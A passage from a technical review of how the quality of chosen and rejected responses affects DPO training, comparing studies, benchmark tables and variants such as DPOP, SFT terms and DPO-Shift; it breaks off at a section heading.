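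| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Mixed, including much larger models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks. The difference between 63.4 and 63.0 is too small to show that the weak pairs were better, especially since both teams picked the best of several random seeds. But the weak pairs did match the more expensive ones, and they did so again on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. That model's average rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the weak pairs and to 54.8 with its original data.

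How weak the chosen responses were depends on the task. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore come from moving towards better answers, and explaining it needs no new hypothesis. On IFEval, the Qwen model scored lower than the student, 64.0 against 71.3, yet training raised the student to 78.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice the Qwen model's 17.8. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounted for more than a third of the average gain.

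The pairs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model are better evidence for the hypothesis, since that model scored 11.4 points below the student on average. Training on them still raised the student's score by 2.1 points. On GSM8K, the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored only 66.2.

A model with a low average score can still write good individual responses. Geng and colleagues read through the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models and found maths problems that only the larger model solved, factual questions that it answered in more detail, and short questions where it added an explanation. In one problem about cupcakes, the chosen response gave the correct answer, 4, and the rejected one gave 6.

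Training on the weak pairs made the student more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its average resistance on three jailbreak benchmarks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 with the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 pairs. Its refusals of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1), so for this skill the pairs probably had the better response marked as rejected. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama model is harder to jailbreak than the smaller one, and training on the Llama pairs still lowered resistance to 82.0. The researchers also suspect the Tülu 3 prompts, which all these datasets share.

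### Where the gains stopped

Geng and colleagues then paired the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every possible way. This gave 21 datasets, each with the larger model's response as the chosen one. They had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model from 1 to 5, then compared the average score gap in each dataset with the student's results after DPO.

Performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then stayed roughly level. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models helped less than their gap would predict, probably because the 1.5B model was the only source of chosen responses that was far weaker than the student. A chosen response can therefore be weak enough to limit the gain, even if the rejected one is much worse.

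DPO gains also plateaued as the chosen model improved. Geng and colleagues took the best pairing for each chosen model and found that gains grew until the chosen model was about as good as the student, then changed little. Larger chosen models had an advantage in this comparison because they had more possible partners, six for the 72B model and only one for the 1.5B model. The plateau is more convincing because it appeared despite that advantage.

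SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model still gave larger gains than SFT on responses from the 72B model, perhaps partly because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained to imitate people and GPT-4o, so more imitation had less to add.

Two datasets lowered the student's score even though their chosen responses were excellent. One paired the 72B model with the 32B model, and the other paired it with the 14B model. In both runs, the chosen and rejected responses all became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that this form of likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. This may be right, but pairing the 32B and 14B models did not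 push the student below its starting score, although both are also much stronger than the student. High-quality chosen responses therefore do not guarantee improvement, and the experiments do not show what distinguishes the harmful pairs from the others.

### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting points into two classes. A point's correct label depends on which side of a plane it is on, and a vector θ* perpendicular to the plane describes a perfect classifier. The student and two teachers are classifiers of the same kind, each with its own vector. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and θ*. Accuracy is 80% at 36° and 50% at 90°, which is no better than guessing.

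The better teacher supplies the chosen labels and the worse one supplies the rejected labels. On average, training moves the student in the direction θ_c − θ_r, the difference between the teachers' vectors after each is scaled to length 1. Each vector has a component along θ* and a component perpendicular to it, which represents the teacher's errors. The better teacher's component along θ* is larger, so the difference always has a positive component along θ*, however weak both teachers are. The difference between their errors also remains.

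Write α for the cosine of the angle between a classifier and θ*, and e for the error part of its vector, with subscripts 0 for the student, c for the chosen teacher and r for the rejected one. Training initially improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The second term does harm if the chosen teacher makes the same kind of errors as the student and helps if the rejected teacher does.

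Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, which makes the first term about 0.096. If all their errors are unrelated, the second term is zero and the student improves. But if the student's errors are unrelated to the rejected teacher's and have a cosine above 0.25 with the chosen teacher's, the left side is negative and training makes the student worse from the first step.

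Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so randomly drawn teachers usually have unrelated errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with these accuracies would help the student. But language models learn from overlapping text, so they probably share many mistakes with the student. Two teachers from the same model family may also share mistakes with each other, and those cancel in the subtraction.

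The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. In the example with unrelated errors, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to about 80.2%. If training goes on for too long, the student's vector turns towards θ_c − θ_r and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below that of both teachers, so Geng and colleagues require training to stop early. The heading experiment may have failed for a similar reason, with the first steps going in the right direction but training continuing far past the point where more headings were useful.

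The proof also doesn't cover pairs in which both answers are wrong. There are only two labels, so if the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel, and if they disagree, one of them is right. The student therefore learns only from pairs that contain a correct label, and the chosen label is the correct one more often than not. This is more like the cupcake problem than like two unsafe answers to the same request.

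### The case for better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* bases its argument on the DPO optimum described earlier. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently for each prompt, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_ref cancels and the optimum is π_w, the distribution of chosen responses. According to the study, this suggests that a model cannot become much better than its chosen responses.

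At the usual values of β, however, the same formula allows the policy to become better than the chosen responses. Suppose the rejected responses come from the reference model, which writes poor, medium and good responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chosen responses are slightly better, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the ratio of 4/3 for good responses becomes a factor of about 18. The optimal policy then writes good responses 93% of the time, although only 40% of the chosen responses were good. This requires some good responses in the data, but real models can go further by generalizing, as in the heading experiment, where no pair contained 81 headings.

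The study's ceiling does apply in one situation, when the chosen responses stay fixed while the rejected ones come from the current policy throughout training. The gradient of log π averages to zero over a policy's own samples, because raising the probability of some samples must lower that of others. So at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the push away from the rejected responses cancels on average. For small β, DPO is then close to SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so weak chosen responses would harm it as they harm SFT.

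The experiments match this prediction when the chosen responses are good. After training on the best available responses to UltraFeedback prompts, the model scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 with this form of DPO and 35.8 with SFT. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

The reverse case helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could learn from its own answers in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. The push towards those chosen answers should roughly cancel, leaving a push away from the weaker model's answers. The match is only approximate because the researchers generated the chosen answers by taking the most likely token at each step rather than sampling at random.

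### What happened when the chosen response improved

For its main experiments, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* collected five responses to each prompt from several sources. A separate reward model scored them, and the researchers labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations, with three random seeds for each result. These are the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts:

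| Chosen / rejected | Average reward of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

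Even the low-over-worst pairs doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score. Better chosen responses added as much as 10.7 points more, but in the four rows with the same rejected responses, the gap between chosen and rejected grows along with the quality of the chosen response. The last row partly separates the two, since its gap is smaller than that of the low-over-worst pairs but its AlpacaEval 2 score is 7.8 points higher.

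Weak pairs were less reliable on the 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. Training on pairs with a poor response chosen over the worst one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered the score on IFEval, which measures instruction-following, from 74.3 to 66.5. When the chosen responses were the best ones, AlpacaEval 2 rose to 20.9 and IFEval fell only to 72.3.

The study also built six UltraFeedback datasets to separate quality from the gap more carefully:

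| Average reward of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The first two datasets have the same chosen responses, as do the next two, and a wider gap made little difference within either pair (1.4 and 0.8 points). Datasets with nearly equal gaps but chosen responses of different quality differed by 8.7 points (the first and fifth rows) and 7.1 points (the fourth and sixth). Each extra point of reward for the chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while each extra point of gap added 0.3 to 0.9.

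Improving the chosen response while holding the gap fixed also improves the rejected one, so the "quality" effect comes from improving both. But in the datasets with shared chosen responses, improving only the rejected response did not help, so the improvement must have come mainly from the chosen response.

### Can both findings be right?

The two studies' findings about the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses are compatible. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping once it is large enough, and the experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may all have used gaps larger than that. The two sets of gaps can't be compared directly because one study measured them with GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 and the other used a reward model with a different scale.

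The two studies differ on whether better chosen responses keep helping once they match the quality of the student's own. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit beyond that point. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found steady gains up to the best responses available, but it does not report its reward model's scores for the student's own answers. If the student usually wrote answers close to the best tier, most of the chosen responses tested were worse than its own, and both studies' findings suggest that better responses help in that range. If the student was closer to the low tier, the results contradict each other. Scoring a sample of the student's answers with the same reward model would show which case applies.

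The choice of benchmarks explains some of the difference. Switching from low-over-worst to best-over-worst UltraFeedback pairs raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 10.7 points and scores on the other four benchmarks by an average of 2.9. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, which would make such a change look much smaller. AlpacaEval 2 also uses an AI judge, which may give higher scores for the same stylistic features as the reward model that ranked the responses.

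The choice of benchmark can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Geng and colleagues also measured AlpacaEval 2. Trained on their pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models, the student scored 36.1, nearly the same as the 36.5 that the other study reached with its best responses. Geng and colleagues had many more prompts, up to 264,806, which may have made up for weaker responses.

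Another possible explanation is how the responses differ from each other and from the student's own. In the Qwen pairs, one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, so whatever the first model does better recurs across the dataset. The tiers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mix several sources, so a low-ranked response may beat the worst one for a different reason each time. A consistent difference should be easier to learn, though neither study tested this.

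Results may also depend on how likely the student is to write the responses itself. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* replaced some responses in 10% of its pairs with samples from the student, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 for a dataset with the best chosen responses. For a dataset with weaker ones, the score rose only one or two points, to 27.7, so the student's samples did not make up for poor chosen responses.

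The training procedures also differed. Geng and colleagues divided each log-ratio by the response's length, used a correspondingly larger β of 5 or 10, trained for one pass through the data, and tuned the settings separately for each dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the standard DPO loss with a β of 0.1, trained for two passes, and kept the same settings for every dataset. Separate tuning gets the best result from a weak dataset, so it tends to narrow the differences between datasets. With fixed settings, some of the apparent effect of quality may come from the settings suiting one dataset better than another.

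These results mean that chosen responses slightly below the model's level can be worth using when better ones are expensive, but much weaker ones help less. If better responses cost little more, the evidence favours using them, as long as the rejected responses are clearly worse.

### From weak pairs to released models

The hypothesis soon influenced the training of released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work. Its reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. For their DPO stage, the developers paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. They compared DPO and SFT on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, using ten benchmarks:

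| Model | Average | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, source of chosen responses | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Student before training | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Student after more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

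This repeats the contrast between SFT and DPO with a newer model and much longer responses. It does not show that weak chosen responses are enough, because the model that wrote them outscored the student by almost 13 points. The developers suspect that SFT failed because the student had already learned from even better examples. They may be right, but the failure is still odd, because the new responses came from a model that beat the student on every benchmark in the table. The settings of the extra SFT could also have contributed, as could a mismatch between the new responses and those the student had learned to write.

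Training on the pairs did not improve every skill in which the two Qwen models differed. Qwen3-32B scores 25 points higher than Qwen3-0.6B on IFEval, yet the student's IFEval score fell after DPO. In the final 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, DPO also lowered IFEval, from 83.9 to 80.6, while raising LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. A large difference between the two models in a skill does not guarantee that the pairs teach it, perhaps because many of the prompts don't require that skill.

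The developers finish training with reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems, code and instructions with checkable requirements. They found DPO was still useful as preparation for this stage. In single runs with the 7B model, reinforcement learning after SFT alone gave an average score of 71.9, and adding the DPO stage in between gave 74.1. The IFEval score also recovered, to 82.3.

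The 2026 experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues with s1-7B and s1-3B is closer to the original hypothesis because both models were weaker at maths than the student.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on 150,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. A component called the router chooses which groups of parameters, known as experts, process the token. At first, the loss converged but benchmark accuracy fell below its level before DPO. The same recipe had not caused this problem in a model without experts.

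The cause was load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. DPO changed the most important expert for 54% of tokens with load balancing on, but only 5% with it off. With it off, DPO also improved helpfulness and response quality while preserving reasoning. If the developers had blamed the pairs, they might have thrown away usable data.

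## Do DPOP penalties and SFT terms help when the chosen response is poor?

DPOP penalties and SFT terms help mainly when the chosen response is good. Researchers added them to DPO to stop likelihood displacement, and both are appropriate only if the chosen response should be at least as probable as it already is. If the response is poor, a DPOP penalty can stop the model from lowering its probability, and an SFT term trains the model to write it.

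*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers. Its developers applied the SFT term only to chosen responses because they "did not want to increase the likelihood of poor-quality responses". This precaution makes sense only on the assumption that the chosen responses are good.

### How the DPOP penalty works

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, or DPOP, in 2024. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give a formula equivalent to replacing the DPO margin with

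$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right).$$

The loss is still −log σ(m). The last term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. It is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model, and it grows as the response falls below that level. (*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, whose penalty involves the response that the reference model writes when it always takes the most likely token.)

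Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of −1 and the rejected one −4, with β at 0.1 and λ at 5. Both responses have become less probable, but the rejected one has fallen further. The ordinary margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3, which gives a DPO loss of 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The DPOP penalty subtracts 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 from the margin, leaving −0.2. The loss is then 0.80, above its starting value.

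While the penalty is active, it also makes the chosen response's log-probability count 1 + λ = 6 times as much in the margin as the rejected one's. Raising the chosen log-probability by 1 adds 0.6 to the margin, while lowering the rejected one by 1 adds only 0.1. In the gradient formula of Yuan and colleagues, the chosen response then loses probability only if the inner product of the two responses' gradients exceeds six times the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, rather than just the squared length.

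The penalty discourages the chosen response's probability from falling below its reference value but doesn't prevent it, because a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can offset a small fall in the chosen one's. With λ at 5, the rejected log-probability has to fall by 6 to offset a fall of 1 in the chosen one. Cho and colleagues point out that the DPOP loss, like the DPO loss, can still reach its minimum when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, without any increase in the chosen one's.

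### What the floor protects

In the earlier example with shared parameters, B started with a probability of 0.60, and DPO eventually moved most of the probability to Z, which appeared in no pair. With a DPOP penalty, B would stay close to 0.60, leaving at most about 0.40 for Z. The table compares the average reward in the two cases, with rewards of 0 for B and −2 for W. The last column shows the limit as W's probability goes to zero.

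| Reward of Z | Before training | DPO after two units of movement | B held at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.40 | 1.32 | 0.80 |
| −4 | −1.00 | −2.76 | −1.60 |

The penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the answer that would otherwise gain probability, so the floor limits the damage when that answer is bad but also limits the improvement when it is good.

A floor on the chosen response's probability can also block a correction from another pair. In the example with G, B and W, adding the pair "G over B" to the pair "B over W" reduced B from 0.30 to 0.17. With a DPOP penalty and the same settings as above (β = 0.1, λ = 5), the pair "B over W" would keep B near 0.30 until W's probability had dropped below one in a billion, so G could not rise much above 0.70. If the reference model had written B only 2% of the time, the floor would be at 0.02 and G could rise to about 0.98. How much the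 penalty limits G therefore depends on how often the model gave the poor answer before training.

In a real model, the penalty protects individual texts, each with a tiny probability, so protecting one poor text hardly matters. It becomes a problem when many chosen responses share a fault. This is most likely with on-policy pairs, because a model that often makes a mistake will also make it in the responses it writes for the preference data. Poor responses from other models usually have a low reference probability, so the floor under them is low. But running SFT on the chosen responses before preference training, as Cho and colleagues did, raises the floor by making those responses more probable under the reference model.

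Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a reference model that is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that for a broad family of losses that includes DPO, training that improves the model on the weak prompts must make it worse on the strong ones. This happens because the loss holds the policy to the reference model equally on both sets of prompts. DPOP is outside this family because its penalty depends on the chosen response alone, but it has a similar weakness. It applies the same λ to every prompt, so a penalty strong enough to protect good behaviour on some prompts will also protect faults on others.

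### Why the SFT term has no stopping point

The SFT term adds the negative log-probability of the chosen response to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

Many papers call the SFT term a negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. The constant α sets its weight. Unlike the DPOP penalty, the term does not drop to zero when the chosen response returns to its reference probability. It keeps pushing that probability up until the model writes the response every time.

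With free logits, the SFT term also changes the logits of responses that appear in no pair. DPO on "B over W" raises B's logit, lowers W's and doesn't change G's. A small step on the SFT term changes the logits in proportion to 1 − π(B) for B, −π(G) for G and −π(W) for W. If G, B and W start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, B's logit rises by 0.7 units, G's falls by 0.5 and W's falls by 0.2. The good answer's logit falls more than the worst answer's because the good answer starts out more probable.

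The earlier example included three policies with the same DPO loss but very different average rewards. The next table shows how the DPOP penalty and the SFT term would rank them. The DPOP column gives log(π_ref(B)/π(B)), or zero if B's probability has risen above its reference value. The SFT column gives −log π(B). Lower values in either column mean a lower loss.

| G | B | W | Average reward | DPOP penalty | SFT term |
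|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |

The DPOP penalty applies only to the best of the three policies, and the SFT term is lowest for the worst policy and highest for the best. With the SFT term, the combined loss is lowest when G has zero probability, because moving G's probability to B and W in their existing ratio makes B more likely without changing the margin. This preference for B would be helpful if B were the best answer available.

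How much the SFT term matters depends on α and on whether the developers divide the term by the response's length. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) divide by length in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and use an α of 1 with a β of 0.1. For a 200-token response, the SFT term then acts on the chosen log-probability with a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. DPO's weight is βσ(−margin), which starts at 0.05. The two weights become equal when the margin reaches about 2.9, and beyond that the SFT term's weight is larger. Cho and colleagues analyse a version without the division. With the same α and β, its SFT term has a weight of 1, which is 20 times DPO's initial weight, so the same α can mean very different amounts of imitation in different papers.

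### Weakening the push on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent displacement by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f, usually a little below 1, while leaving the chosen response's reward unchanged. Like the other two methods, it gives the chosen response more weight relative to the rejected one. In the table, w is βσ(−margin), calculated with each method's own margin.

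| Loss | Pull up on the chosen response | Push down on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | w | w |
| DPOP, chosen response above its reference probability | w | w |
| DPOP, chosen response below its reference probability | (1 + λ)w | w |
| DPO with an SFT term | w + α | w |
| DPO-Shift | w | f × w |

Yang and colleagues prove that one step of DPO-Shift raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to one step of DPO if the inner product of the two responses' gradients is positive. The difference is proportional to 1 − f. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they measured with a Llama 3-8B model after SFT. However, they also calculated that DPO-Shift would produce a smaller margin between the two responses than DPO for 81.7% of the pairs.

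A value of f close to 1 does not always stop the chosen response from falling. In the example with Z, after one unit of movement, the next step raises B only if f is below about 0.4. A value above 1 is dangerous; when Yang and colleagues tried 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

They tested Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on MT-Bench, where an AI judge (here GPT-4o) scores answers in short conversations from 1 to 10:

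| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |

They tried 16 settings, including some in which f changed during training. Seven beat DPO for Llama and three did for Qwen. With so many settings and such small differences, some of these wins are probably due to chance. The clearest result is at f = 0.5, where both models scored well below DPO. Smaller values of f made the chosen responses more probable, so past some point, further increases in their probability coincided with worse answers, even on ordinary preference data.

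Yang and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set, perplexity was 4.5 for DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 and 19.0 for DPO, which means the models gave each token a typical probability of about 22% and 5%. They regard this as a potential advantage. But at the same value of f, neither model trained with DPO-Shift scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench. DPO-Shift usually beat DPO when f was near 1 in another test, where a judge compared their answers partly by how close they were to a reference answer from the dataset. Perplexity and the judge's comparison both favor models that resemble the dataset's answers, so if those answers are poor, a better result on either may mean a worse model.

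### When the chosen answers are correct

The best evidence for the SFT term comes from tasks where developers can check the answers. Pang and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K. They paired solutions that reached the right final answer with solutions that did not, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO and an SFT term. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and for the harder MATH problems, using 20 solutions per MATH problem. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

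| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, combining DPO with an SFT term beat either method alone by a wide margin. On MATH, SFT alone gave most of the gain, and DPO alone gave none. Running SFT first and then DPO worked less well than using both at once. During training, the log-probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions fell without the SFT term and rose with it. Further rounds with new solutions raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

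Pang and colleagues checked only the final answers of these chosen solutions. Some of the chosen ARC solutions probably contained bad reasoning, because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The method still improved the model, which suggests that it can tolerate some faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Its advantage over DPO was much smaller on ARC (2.0 points) than on GSM8K (11.3), though the difference may have causes other than faulty reasoning. No chosen solution had a wrong final answer. If every attempt at a GSM8K problem failed, the researchers could use a human-written solution from the dataset, and they left out ARC questions with no correct attempt.

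Pang and colleagues also note that their pairs came mostly from the model itself, so both responses started out fairly probable. They say it is unclear whether the SFT term is necessary when the responses come from other models.

The SFT term does not always help, even when the chosen answers are correct. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to repeated rounds of DPO on maths problems helped only when the starting model was substantially underfitted, meaning that it still had more to learn from its SFT examples. Otherwise the term lowered performance, and the researchers think this was because it pushed the model towards too narrow a range of outputs.

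### The theory of the SFT term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding the SFT term. A finite set of comparisons provides little information about responses that rarely or never appear in it, so the estimated reward for some of them may be far too high. A policy that maximizes this estimate may then shift towards responses that people would dislike, a problem called over-optimization.

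Their remedy is to choose a policy that does well even under an unfavourable reward function. For each policy, they look for a reward function that fits the preference data reasonably well but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a fixed baseline policy. They then choose the policy that does best in this worst case, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. Under certain conditions, the order of the two steps does not matter, and the best policy for any given reward has the exact formula that DPO uses. Substituting that formula leaves the DPO loss plus

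$$-\eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where η is a constant and π_base is the baseline policy. If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is the SFT term.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the SFT term with three responses worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model generates them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only preference pair marks the first as better than the second. One optimal DPO policy splits its probability evenly between the best response and the worst, which is not in the pair. With the SFT term added, the only optimal policy always generates the best response.

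The example works because the chosen response is the best one. If the only pair is "B over W", the same reasoning leads to a policy that always writes B, because the method steers the policy away from responses missing from the data, including the good one. B has a reward of 0, so that policy's average reward is 0, below the reference model's 0.60.

This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that, with enough data, the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover. Pairs of B and W do not cover a policy that usually writes G, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO gets no signal to move towards a high-quality response absent from the pairs, and neither the DPOP penalty nor the SFT term supplies one.

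The theory requires only that the data cover the baseline policy, so the baseline need not be good. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline in their experiments but mention the initial model's responses as another option. With the latter, the extra term is smallest when the policy equals the initial model, so it keeps the model near its starting point instead of pulling it towards the chosen responses. This would be safer when the model writes better answers than the dataset contains, but it would also preserve the model's faults.

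### Tests on ordinary preference data

Cho and colleagues compared DPO and DPOP in a toy test with four prompts and four possible responses to each. DPOP kept the chosen response's probability from falling but did not raise it much, and for one prompt it stayed almost exactly at the reference value. Some responses outside the preference pairs gained probability under both methods.

They then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, far longer than usual. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. DPOP made the chosen responses somewhat more likely and kept the model close to the reference model. An SFT term brought the probability of the chosen responses close to 100% but moved the model far from the reference model.

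The differences on benchmarks were small. The IFEval columns show models trained on UltraFeedback, and the GSM8K column shows models trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

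Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. DPOP and the SFT term each beat DPO in two of the three columns, but not the same two. Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much making the rejected response less likely can reduce the loss. In their theoretical setting with one pair, its optimal policy always writes the chosen response, so it relies on the quality of that response at least as much as DPOP does.

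These results do not show how the methods perform when the chosen responses are worse than the model's usual output. Many UltraFeedback winners are weak by later standards, but the responses of a model with 0.5 billion parameters may well be weaker still. The 7B model is more likely to write better responses than the chosen ones, yet the SFT term did not lower its score either. This is possibly because Cho and colleagues had already trained both models to imitate the chosen responses before preference training, which left the term less room to make their output worse.

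In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but most of the chosen responses were good, so the experiment only partly tests whether the term helps when they are poor. Razin and colleagues also suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following and may need no remedy. Geng and colleagues found lower scores after SFT on weak responses, which is indirect evidence that an SFT term would do harm with poor data.

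A more direct test would train the same model separately with DPO, DPOP and DPO plus an SFT term, varying only the quality of the chosen responses. The ranked responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* would be suitable. If the argument above is right, the SFT term should compare least favorably with plain DPO when the chosen response is ranked low and the rejected response is the lowest-ranked. This disadvantage should shrink or reverse as the chosen response improves.

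### How laboratories used the SFT term

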